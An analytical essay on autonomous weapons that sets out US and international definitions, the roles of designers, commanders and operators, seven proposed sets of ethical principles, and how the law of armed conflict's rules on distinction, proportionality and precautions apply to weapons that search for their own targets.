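# Ethical principles for people who use autonomous weapons, and the human as the weapon's designer

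## What autonomous weapons do and where people decide

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, uses sensors and software to select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its user describes in advance the type of target and roughly where to look for it, rather than choosing a specific target as they would with a rifle or an ordinary bomb.

Autonomous weapons are older than the present wave of AI. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s. The article also describes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until they find a target to dive into. The V2U reportedly uses AI to pick targets even where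 jamming has cut the radio link, though the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral party. Much of the ethical debate about these weapons concerns which decisions people still make when they use one, so it helps to go through a single attack step by step.

### One engagement, from design to strike

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the detect-to-engage sequence, or the kill chain. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, the former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work (2021) describes a weapon whose sequence is unusually clear. The US military developed this weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt ballistic missile launchers, whose crews hid, fired and drove away. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded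 it. The example below assumes that it did and follows one LOCAAS to its target.

Designers make the earliest decisions. They give the weapon a library of approved target signatures, and its software compares sensor readings with that library. If nothing matches, the weapon does not attack. The pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target is called its target profile. "Designer" here means anyone whose choices before use determine what the weapon can treat as a target and how it behaves, including engineers, testers and the people who write the requirements.

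Next, the weapon is tasked by a commander, the person with authority to order or approve its use. The commander has reason to think that launchers are hiding in a region, and assigns the weapon an area to search and a period in which to do it. LOCAAS could fly out as far as 70 miles and then search a "kill box" of 62 square miles. The commander sends a weapon that searches because the launchers' location within the box is unknown.

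Then an operator activates the weapon and, where the system allows it, can watch or stop it. Until activation, people can call off the attack by doing nothing.

Once launched, the weapon flies to the box, searches, detects an object, classifies it, finds a match in its library and attacks, without anyone having looked at the object. In principle, two more human decisions are possible. An operator could supervise by watching what the weapon finds, and could abort the attack if it looked wrong. Both would have needed a data link, which Work says would have made LOCAAS more expensive and given the enemy something new to interfere with. Pentagon leaders feared unintended engagements, especially with larger search areas or longer missions, and they shelved the weapon. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target, and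 includes unacceptable collateral damage.

Other weapons do let people supervise them and abort an attack. The Patriot air defence system and the Aegis system on US warships both have an automatic mode for missile raids too large for a crew to handle, and in both the crew can quickly take back control. This matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace.

Designer, commander and operator are roles, and one person can hold more than one. An officer who has authority to approve a launch and also carries it out is both commander and operator. A technician who loads a new target profile into a drone at a forward base and then flies it is both designer and operator. The second case may become common, because design continues after a weapon leaves the factory. US policy requires tests to confirm that people can rapidly reprogram AI-enabled weapons on new data, and whoever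 reprograms a weapon between missions is changing what it will attack.

### The American definitions

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A Patriot battery in automatic mode therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even when its crew is watching the screens closely.

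A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is one that the military intends to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else itself, including tracking and ranking the targets, timing the shot and steering itself to the target. Some work distinguishes the two kinds of weapon by the order of events, since a person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, while an autonomous weapon's target is chosen after a person activates it.

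Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". The phrase covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of target, such as one model of tank wherever it is found. LOCAAS counts as autonomous because its users would have given it a type of target and an area.

US policy forbids none of these categories. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve or watch every strike. Some readers of the directive mistakenly believe that it does. The rival standard in international debate is "meaningful human control". Its supporters define it in different ways, but all want people to keep substantive control over the weapon's use of force, and some hold that a person must be able to switch the weapon off at any step.

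The US Department of Defense first issued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012, amended it slightly in May 2017 and reissued it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, noted that the reissue kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon. In June 2026 the US president ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have come out by early October, so the 2023 wording is the one to use for now.

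### Weapons that sit on the line

The definitions are hard to apply to some real weapons. The best-known example is the CBU-105, a bomb the US Air Force has had since 1999 and US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An operator selects a group of enemy vehicles and releases the bomb. The bomb guides itself to a point over the group and releases 40 submunitions, which Work calls "skeets". Each skeet finds an armoured vehicle with laser and infrared sensors and attacks it. One bomb can cover an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet.

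Each of the CBU-105's forty skeets picks which vehicle to destroy, and no person approves the choice. US policy still calls the bomb semi-autonomous because a person selected the group of vehicles. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target "or a specific group of targets", so under that definition a person had already selected the targets before the bomb released any skeets.

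This view has some merit. If every vehicle in the column is an enemy tank, which skeet hits which tank seems to make no moral difference. A person has looked at this column, or at good information about it, and judged it hostile. The commander using the LOCAAS, by contrast, would have judged only that launchers were probably somewhere in an area about 2,300 times as large.

But the skeets look for armoured vehicles, and nothing in Work's description ties them to the group that the operator had in mind. An armoured vehicle that drives into the area after release would seem to match as well as any other, whoever is in it. The label "semi-autonomous" therefore holds only while the vehicles that the sensors can detect are the ones that the operator chose. The directive comes close to saying this about homing missiles that find their target after launch, which it counts as semi-autonomous if their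 users follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the sensor's view when it switches on. So the category depends on a probability, and on how carefully people aim and time the shot. If someone fired the same missile carelessly into crowded airspace, the missile would select its own target to a much greater degree.

A target group can also change between launch and arrival. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the formation is clearly a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the drones now search the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation? If they do, they act roughly as LOCAAS would have, although neither the software nor the order has changed.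 The directive does not specify how close together the members of a group must stay for it to remain the group that the person selected.

Some weapons can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how their owners choose to use them. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can by some accounts carry out a whole mission alone, and has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene. In a 2023 interview, though, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision when the drone finds a possible target. Just Security concludes that a drone capable of serving as an autonomous weapon is reportedly in use as a semi-autonomous one. This fits the US definition, which depends on what the military intends the weapon to do. A change of orders could therefore move the drone from one category to the other without any new engineering.

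The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, waits for the sound of a hostile submarine and then releases a torpedo at it. Work counts it among America's autonomous weapons, and it fits the definition as written, but the directive exempts mines.

### In, on and out of the loop

Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe the human's role in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon performs a step and waits for a person to act before continuing. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon can run through the whole sequence but a person watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene after activation. People usually match "in" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on" to supervised autonomous weapons and "out" to the remaining autonomous ones.

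Weapons that US policy calls semi-autonomous are usually described as having a human in the loop, but the two terms correspond only roughly. Skeets and homing missiles both belong to this category, yet a skeet operates without human input, as does a homing missile in its last seconds.

Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who was the first chief responsible AI ethics officer of the US Department of the Air Force, thinks the whole "loop" vocabulary does more harm than good. In the magazine Providence in November 2024, he says he has lost count of how often officials have assured audiences that Pentagon policy always keeps a human in the loop. He points out that this has never been the policy except for nuclear weapons, where the commitment appears in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

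His main example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991 and that hardly anyone thinks of as a killer robot. A fighter pilot's radar shows a "track", a moving object in the air. After establishing that the track is hostile, the pilot releases the missile. It flies to a preset volume of space, turns on its own radar, picks up the track and works out the best path to intercept it. Nobody helps the missile choose its course, so a human is in the loop only if the loop includes the pilot's earlier judgement that the track is hostile. People who say "in the loop" seldom specify whether they include that judgement or mean only the missile's flight.

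Chapa also objects, more fundamentally, that people who ask where the human stands in relation to the loop take the machine's task as given and then look for a place to fit a person in. He would instead define the human's task first and then ask where a machine can help with it.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official still assured Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", in a report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If Chapa is right, the assurance means little until somebody lists the critical decisions. The report was about new US targeting doctrine, approved that April but not published, which anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. So it is also uncertain how much people will decide at the start of the loop. The AMRAAM pilot worked out that the track was hostile. If software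 had done that and the pilot had only agreed, the missile would be no more autonomous, but a person would have decided much less. For a similar reason, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that policy should treat the whole kill chain as the weapon system.

Brennan Deveraux takes Chapa's example further than Chapa does. In *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, he cites Chapa and concludes that a human is always in the loop, and always in control, because humans design these weapons, task them, and choose when and where to use them. Chapa's argument shows only that the phrase "human in the loop" is ambiguous, which is a reason to stop relying on it. If the loop is defined broadly enough, there is a human in it for every weapon ever made, including a buried landmine, so having a human in the loop does not distinguish responsible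 use from reckless use.

The AMRAAM example suggests specifying which decision a person makes, rather than whether the person is "in the loop". The pilot judged that a particular aircraft was hostile. The operator of a CBU-105 makes a judgment about a column of vehicles and leaves the choice among them to the skeets. The crew of a Patriot in automatic mode has judged that a raid is under way and can still stop the system from firing. With LOCAAS, a person would have chosen only a type of object and an area. The weapon would have relied on its designers' library to identify particular objects. People make decisions in all four cases, so the question is which of these decisions a human must make for the use of force to be ethical.

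## The principles proposed for those who use them

Since 2013, philosophers, officials and states have tried to list what people must decide, know and answer for when they use an autonomous weapon. Seven of these lists cover most of the range of opinion short of a ban. Some are mostly for engineers and procurement staff, who will be far away when anyone launches the weapon, while three are mainly for the commander and the operator.

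### What each list asks, and of whom

The most widely backed list is also one of the least specific. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, adopted 11 guiding principles. These affirm that the law of armed conflict applies to the weapons, and that states should check new weapons for legality and guard them against hacking and theft. Work and Deveraux both quote the principle that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons throughout the weapon's life, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

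Another of the 11 principles allows people and machines to interact in various forms and at various stages of the weapon's life cycle. A government that wants a person watching every strike can accept this, and so can one that relies on careful design. FUNAG, a foundation attached to Brazil's foreign ministry, has published Brazil's roadmap for putting the principles into practice. But the principles don't specify what a commander should do before a particular launch.

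Six years earlier, Lucas (2013), a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, had proposed 11 much more specific precepts in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*. He argues that a lawful and justified mission stays lawful and justified when reliable software replaces the pilot, unless international law already forbids the weapon itself. He also holds that armed forces owe their own people as little risk as possible and have no duty to match the enemy's equipment. His test, named after the roboticist Ronald Arkin, allows a machine to replace people at a task once it has been shown to comply with the law and the rules of engagement at least as reliably as people do in similar circumstances. If it would comply more reliably and also lower the risk to one's own side, using it becomes a moral duty.

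Applying the test requires first measuring how well people perform, which is also one of the precepts. The result holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. A weapon might recognise tanks better than soldiers do in open desert but worse in a town.

Most of the remaining precepts address designers and manufacturers. People who skip or falsify safety tests would face prosecution, in some cases for war crimes. Everyone who builds, buys or uses the systems would have to attend a seminar of at least eight hours and sign a copy of the precepts. Only one precept deals directly with the decision to attack. It prohibits people from delegating that decision "solely to an unmanned system in the absence of human oversight".

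The Pentagon's five AI principles of February 2020 cover all military AI, including software unrelated to weapons. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This means people must use appropriate judgment and care, limit unintended bias, keep methods and data open to audit, test for safety and effectiveness, and be able to neutralise a system that behaves in unintended ways.

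In *Taming the Killer Robot* (2022), Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt expanded these five principles to 11, borrowing from the codes of civilian technology firms. They reason that armies and carmakers face similar problems, such as opaque software, biased data and recognition errors that can kill. The comparison has limits, because self-driving cars don't face an enemy who shoots at them or sets out decoys.

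Their principles are mainly for the people who design and buy weapons. A weapon should be politically legitimate, lawful in its own country, compatible with allies' systems, explainable, certified as safe, free of unjust bias and designed to limit environmental harm. It should be ethical by design, and it should let soldiers flourish, which includes keeping their skills. It should operate within a system of human control and accountability, though a person need not be in or on the loop when it kills. It should also fail safely, for example by shutting itself down when it detects a fault. They favour a weapon that would cancel an attack ordered by a person if it detected a Red Cross symbol or people who had surrendered, so that the designer's decision would override the commander's.

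The Canberra Working Group, an expert group that included the British ethicist Peter Lee, wrote for the people who command. It set out six principles in 2020 in E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (the initials stand for lethal autonomous weapon systems), and took no position on whether anyone should build such weapons. Four of the six are fairly general:

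- The law of armed conflict applies.
- People are responsible for using the weapon.
- The normal procedures of command cover it.
- Autonomy should give commanders more control over the outcome they want.

The other two principles give commanders more practical guidance. One extends reasonable foreseeability to these weapons, so that people answer for effects they did not intend but could have foreseen. The other requires higher-ranking and more immediate authorisation as the danger to civilians increases. It also limits how long the weapon may run by itself, presumably because a forecast made at launch becomes less reliable with time. In an appendix, the group compares the checks before a bomber's mission with those for a remotely piloted aircraft and a future autonomous one, and expects the essential checks to stay much the same.

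Lee defends the weapons more openly in his own work, *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, where he holds that violence by an autonomous weapon is not inherently wrong and can be morally necessary when it leads to less harm than the alternative.

Deveraux's January 2026 framework is the closest of the seven to a staff manual. Its four pillars are certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. He proposes that the US military train and certify the people who plan the use of these weapons and launch them, state which commanders may approve a launch and what they must do first, limit what the weapons may target and where they may be used, and investigate what goes wrong.

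### Work's seven principles

Work wrote his seven principles for combat because he thought existing policy left a gap between a person's decision to use a weapon and what the weapon then does. In substance, they are these:

1. A responsible chain of human command must guide and oversee any use of the weapon. It sets the objectives, methods, rules of engagement and limits. The duty falls on the whole chain, from headquarters down.

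2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill someone. Activating an autonomous weapon is such a decision, so software that ordered a launch by itself would break this principle however accurate it was.

3. People cannot transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines under any circumstances. The legal duties to tell soldiers from civilians, to avoid excessive civilian harm and to take precautions bind persons, and a weapon cannot make a legal judgment for them.

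4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must have sufficient information about its expected performance, the target, the surroundings and the context, including whether civilians are in the area. This calls for clear doctrine and adequate training. A commander who has no idea whether refugees are crossing the search area could not meet it.

5. Once a person has started a sequence that is intended to end in lethal force, the weapon may complete it without further human oversight. It must stay within authorised limits, including limits of space and time.

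6. The weapon's choice of a target satisfies the US standard of appropriate human judgment if it is part of a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". Having a person in or on the loop is therefore optional. Commanders add supervision where the weapon's expected use, or compliance with the other principles, calls for it.

7. Commanders must take appropriate action if they get evidence that the weapon may be behaving wrongly, and somebody must investigate any unintended engagement against noncombatants. Possible causes run from faulty design and poor training to hacking. The principle creates no duty to go looking for evidence, and if the weapon has no data link, the first evidence may be the wrong strike.

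Five of these principles impose duties that most people on either side of the debate could accept, at least in outline. The fifth and sixth principles instead grant permissions: they allow the weapon to finish an attack alone and treat the earlier human judgment as sufficient. Someone who believes a person must be able to stop the weapon at any step could accept the rest and still reject the list as a whole because of these two.

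### May the weapon finish alone?

Work's main argument for optional supervision uses the CBU-105 and its 40 skeets. Only seconds pass between the skeets' release and their attacks, so to keep a human in the loop, the Air Force would need 40 operators, each watching one skeet and allowing or aborting its attack. He adds that nobody has ever demanded this of unguided weapons. If a rule required it only for precise weapons, commanders might go back to imprecise ones and kill more civilians. In the Second World War, half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany fell more than 3,300 feet from the target.

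This seems right about the skeets, but it is much less conclusive about LOCAAS, which hunts missile launchers. One operator could look at a picture of one suspected launcher, and would have more time during a search than during a skeet's fall. The objection to supervision is then that a data link is expensive and vulnerable. Both drawbacks depend on the technology and the enemy, and a commander might reasonably accept them when civilians are near.

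The comparison with unguided weapons also overlooks how the target is selected. An artillery shell cannot be recalled, but it does not select its own target, and its crew accepts uncertainty about where it will land. The user of a searching weapon also accepts uncertainty about which object it will attack. Greater accuracy does not reduce this second uncertainty, because an accurate weapon can still select the wrong object.

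Work's position has some support in older ideas about war. Lee points out that neither conventional just war ethics nor the law requires continuous human control of a weapon. If so, people who want humans to have the power to stop a weapon are asking for something new and need to argue for it. One possible argument is that continuous control mattered less when weapons did not search for their own targets.

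Much of the disagreement is about whether choosing a type of target and an area counts as deciding to attack a target. Work's wording supports both answers. He plainly means to cover autonomous weapons, since his second principle mentions the decision to activate them. But his example of what a weapon may finish alone is an attack on targets or groups that operators have "designated for attack", and he requires sufficient information about the lawfulness of attacking "a specific target". The LOCAAS commander has no specific target at launch, so on a strict reading of the fourth principle, the commander does not yet know enough to approve the strike that the fifth lets the weapon complete.

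One way to reconcile the two is to apply the condition that commanders must add supervision when the other principles require it. If the commander knows enough at launch, as with a column of enemy tanks alone in the desert, nobody needs to watch. If only the weapon's own sensors can provide the missing information during the search, somebody has to review that information before the strike, or the attack should not go ahead. Supervision would then be optional only for users who already know enough. Work does not draw this conclusion, but it follows fairly naturally from his text.

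Lucas's ban on delegating an attack without human oversight raises the same difficulty. A LOCAAS mission complies with the ban if the launch is the decision to attack, because a person made that decision. If the decision comes when the weapon matches an object to its target library, the mission violates the ban unless someone is watching.

The Pentagon's requirement that AI be governable is also hard to reconcile with optional supervision. Work presents his principles as building on the Pentagon's, but nobody could deactivate a LOCAAS after launch if it had no data link. Under US policy, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the commander's intended time should end it or request human input. This is only a partial answer, because a time limit would not stop a weapon that misidentified a bus with high confidence before the time ran out.

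### The lists side by side

The table compares the seven lists. Its last column concerns someone outside the military or company involved, working from records or visible events.

| List | Mainly addressed to | Stage | Must a person be able to stop the weapon? | Could an outsider tell that someone had broken it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas, 2013 | Designers, makers, buyers and users | Mostly design and testing | Unclear; requires human oversight of the decision to attack | Partly: benchmarks and signed forms leave records |
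| States' guiding principles, 2019 | States | Whole life of the weapon | No; interaction may take various forms | Rarely |
| Pentagon AI principles, 2020 | Pentagon staff and those who work for them | Mostly design and testing, some use | Yes, if the system behaves in unintended ways | Rarely, without access to test results |
| Canberra Working Group, 2020 | Commanders and developers | Mostly authorisation and use | No; limits how long it runs alone | Rarely: it fixes no ranks or time limits |
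| Work, 2021 | Commanders and operators | Launch to investigation | No; supervision is discretionary | Partly: a failure to investigate could show |
| Galliott and colleagues, 2022 | Designers, buyers and armed forces | Mostly design | Not always; shutdown by a person is one option | Partly: missing certification could show |
| Deveraux, 2026 | Commanders, planners and operators | Training to investigation | No | Partly: certificates, orders and reports leave records |

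Nearly all the lists keep responsibility with people, and most require users to understand the weapon. They differ mainly in how they would ensure this. Deveraux wants a formal qualification, with simulated missions and an entry in the soldier's record, while Lucas asks for a day's seminar and a signature. States have moved in this direction since 2019. Deveraux reports that the group of experts that states set up under the treaty called in 2023 for trained operators and for limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of the weapon's operation.

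The lists differ on harm that nobody could have foreseen. Under the Canberra principles in E-International Relations, people remain responsible for intended and foreseeable effects, which seems to leave no one responsible for the rest. Work takes a stricter view, writing that when a weapon's behaviour is significantly uncertain, people must take responsibility for the uncertainty itself. Galliott and colleagues similarly treat opaque software as a calculated risk that both users and makers have chosen to take. Lucas would apply product liability law to random malfunctions that occur despite due care, so victims would receive compensation even if no one was at fault.

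Work's answer seems the best for commanders. Someone who cannot predict what a weapon will do usually knows this and can decide not to launch it.

### Does "appropriate" set a standard?

Deveraux counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's short directive on autonomous weapons. The directive requires operators to use the weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. He objects that this would apply equally to any weapon. Delegates at the UN talks have also called both "appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control" too vague and subjective. Work also considers existing policy not specific enough, though he uses the phrases "sufficient" information and "appropriate" action in his own list.

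Defenders of such words reply that the right level of care varies with the situation. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) holds that the relevant question is when commanders must take greater care, not which technology they use. The Canberra group partly answers this question by requiring higher authority as the danger to civilians grows. Galliott and colleagues present their general principles as necessary but not sufficient to guide action, and expect armed forces to add guidance for particular scenarios, based on past actions and their results.

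Vague standards work in some fields. Civil courts in many countries apply a duty of "reasonable care", and their rulings over many cases have made it specific enough for a driver or a surgeon to use. "Appropriate human judgment" has no comparable body of public rulings. "Appropriate" could acquire a meaning if armed forces published their investigations and explained which decisions had failed to meet the standard. Until that happens, the variation between situations is a reason to write more guidance rather than less.

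Deveraux would solve the problem by defining appropriate judgment in policy. A trained and certified staff would meet the definition if it planned a lawful attack through the proper process. This is an improvement in one respect, because an investigator can check whether the staff held certificates and completed the process. But a staff can complete every step and still plan badly, and critics of autonomous weapons mostly worry about the quality of the decision.

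A reply to the Canberra principles, also in E-International Relations, gives an example from the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. US forces used software, nicknamed "Bugsplat", to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. It predicted that 22 of the 30 planned attacks would each kill more than 30 civilians. According to the reply, General Tommy Franks told his staff to go ahead with all 30 attacks.

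The software gave a warning and the general proceeded anyway, so this was not quite the case the reply describes, of commanders deferring to an algorithm so that they could tick a box. The attacks had a responsible human, a chain of command and an explicit forecast, and so would have met much of what the Canberra group asks about responsibility, foreseeability and command. But at least in this telling, there was no number of expected deaths at which an attack had to be refused. The word "appropriate" would not have set one, and neither would a certified planning process. The proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict forbids excessive civilian harm, but it does not fix a number either.

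### Do lists of principles change anything?

A sceptic may accept that a principle is clear but doubt that anyone will follow it. Google is the usual example. After its staff protested over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, the company published AI principles and set up an ethics board. The board lasted barely a week because of public discord over its members. Galliott and colleagues recount this and concede that critics may call such lists of principles "ethics washing".

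They propose that independent experts with access to classified operations oversee compliance, and that the public receive heavily redacted reports. They take some comfort from the Google affair, because the publicity showed that an expert group can put pressure on a very large company. The evidence is weak, since the board collapsed before it had found any breach, and the pressure came from staff and the public, who knew about the project. Most of them would know nothing about a classified weapon.

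The same paper considers the danger that principles conflict. Its example is a choice between soldiers' wellbeing and the environment, which it would settle using just war theory and the law of armed conflict. Lucas's precepts can produce a harder case. Suppose that a machine would obey the law slightly better than soldiers do, but that they would have to set it up under fire. Lucas requires both the most compliant means available and the least possible risk to one's own people, but he does not rank the two, so a commander would have to choose without help from the precepts.

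Lucas argues for written principles by comparing them with a treaty. He thinks a ban would be unenforceable against states that have little regard for international law, and that ignored treaties weaken respect for law in general. He prefers "soft law", in which the people who develop and use a technology agree on good practice and write it down. But a state willing to ignore a treaty is unlikely to follow a list of good practices. Some of his own precepts also rely on hard law, since they call for prosecutions before national courts or the International Criminal Court.

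His other reason is more persuasive. A written list lets people see where they already agree and what they still have to argue about. His own precepts, for example, show that people have not settled what "human oversight" of an attack requires.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, draws on a Harvard study of 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and civil society. It treats their common themes as support for binding rules. This is reasonable but limited, because a government may endorse human control in a statement precisely because the statement does not bind it.

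O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons* describes the dispute as one between two views of norms. On the first, states may reinterpret or modify norms that stand in the way of a new weapon. On the second, which her title suggests she favours, security depends on legal principles that rest on moral ones and may not be revised in this way. Someone who holds the second view could suspect that principles for using autonomous weapons reinterpret existing norms without saying so.

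The history of the submarine gives that suspicion some support. The reply in E-International Relations uses it to argue that the law can restrain a new weapon without a ban. This is part of its defence of the Canberra principles that existing law applies and that proper use depends on context. By its account, warships had a duty to rescue survivors from the ships they sank, but customary law soon excused submarines because they had no room for survivors and risked being sunk if they stopped. It took two world wars to develop effective restraints. The example shows that states can regulate a weapon after it comes into use, but that they may first loosen the rules to accommodate it.

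In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that the rules and limits the UN General Assembly has called for already exist in US policy, which applies throughout the Department of Defense. He adds that the US military was the first to publish ethical principles for AI.

Deptula is right that a department's policy can bind its staff far more tightly than a scholar's list of principles, because an officer who ignores the policy risks their career. But the department writes and interprets the policy and can change it, as the June 2026 order to update the directive shows. The policy gives other states no right to hold the department to the current text.

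## What the law of armed conflict already requires

The law of armed conflict, unlike a department's policy, consists of duties that states owe one another. Most of it is older than the debate over autonomous weapons and does not mention them, but it covers attacks with any weapon. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties.

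### Three rules about attacks

The basic rule is distinction, which under Article 48 means that the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank qualifies by its nature, and a bus carrying troops qualifies by its use until it returns to carrying civilians.

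Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits directing attacks at civilians. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Article 41 protects soldiers who clearly surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both are forecasts, so a commander can follow the rule and still cause a terrible result, or break it and by luck hurt nobody.

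Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Other weapons treaties define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations.

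All these duties fall on people. Article 57 places most of the precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the duty to cancel also applies to those who carry it out. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, government experts at the UN have considered, as a possible basis for consensus, the statement that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not machines". So a commander cannot plead that the weapon, rather than its user, failed to distinguish. These articles mostly don't apply to engineers, because an engineer who worked on the weapon years before the war has usually not planned or decided on any attack. But a technician who loads a new target profile on the eve of a mission may well count as someone who plans an attack.

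The Protocol requires people who are unsure whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. This rule can be awkward to apply to autonomous weapons, because a weapon's software produces only a score for how well an object matches its target profile. Somebody has to decide in advance how low a score amounts to doubt.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Türkiye are also outside it. Customary law fills much of the gap. These rules bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, includes distinction, proportionality and precautions in its study of custom. The United States accepts the substance of all three as binding, but not that every phrase of the Protocol has become custom.

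### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty is less clearly customary law than the rules on attacks, and the ICRC's study of customary law does not list it. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, as a matter of policy, and its directive on autonomous weapons requires legal reviews.

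A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, and then whether people can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects when they use it as expected. For an ordinary bomb, the second question depends largely on blast and accuracy. For a weapon that searches for its targets, the reviewer also needs to know how often civilian objects match the target profile in different surroundings. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that some anti-tank weapons find vehicles by their sound or by ground vibration, and may mistake farm machinery for tanks. Such a weapon could be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in farmland at harvest time. A useful review therefore sets conditions for using the weapon, and somebody has to make sure that the commander knows them.

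States review their own weapons and need not publish the results. Article 36 also does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. The omission hardly mattered for artillery shells, but it matters for drones whose software a unit retrains between missions. States discussed the question in 2026 without settling it. The American and French delegates both listed the review of modified systems as unresolved in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of preparatory talks that September.

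### Is the attack the launch or the strike?

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions concern "attacks", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". With a rifle, the decision to fire and the impact are so close together that there is no need to ask which one is the attack. LOCAAS, the weapon that was to search a kill box for missile launchers, would have flown and searched between the decision to fire and the impact.

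Suppose a commander sends ten such weapons into a kill box. The commander expects six to destroy launchers, three to find nothing, and one to mistake a civilian tanker lorry for a launcher and kill the two people in it.

If the launch counts as the attack, the commander judges proportionality once, beforehand, for the whole mission. That means weighing two civilian deaths against six destroyed launchers, and the attack would probably pass the proportionality test, provided the commander had done what was feasible to avoid the error. An operator who watches the weapons afterwards has no separate judgment of proportionality to make. Surprises after launch don't make the decision unlawful, because under the Rendulic Rule, which comes from a trial of German generals after the Second World War, courts judge people on the information reasonably available to them when they decided.

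If each strike is an attack, the advantage of destroying the launchers cannot justify destroying the lorry. Because the legal duties bind people, a person, normally the operator, would have to judge each strike separately after the weapon has found an object. Destroying the lorry would bring no military advantage, so an operator who recognised it could not approve the strike. With a LOCAAS that has no data link, nobody could make that judgment, so its users could not comply with the law.

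Treating each strike as an attack would in effect legally require a human in the loop. This is hard to reconcile with state practice. States have used mines, homing missiles and the CBU-105's skeets for decades without a fresh judgment before each impact, and gunners don't assess the proportionality of every shell in a barrage.

Treating only the launch as the attack has the opposite problem, because it sets no obvious limit on what one launch can cover. If a weapon could search a province for a month, its commander could make a single forecast for hundreds of strikes. Article 51 rules out one version of this by prohibiting bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. Its drafters had area bombing in mind, but drawing a kill box around a town is rather similar.

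The Protocol seems to fit best with an answer in between, that the attack begins at launch and continues until the weapon has struck or shut down. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack makes sense only if an attack can still be under way after someone has decided on it. On this reading, the commander judges proportionality at launch for everything the weapon can be expected to hit, and anyone who later learns that refugees have entered the box must stop the weapon if they can.

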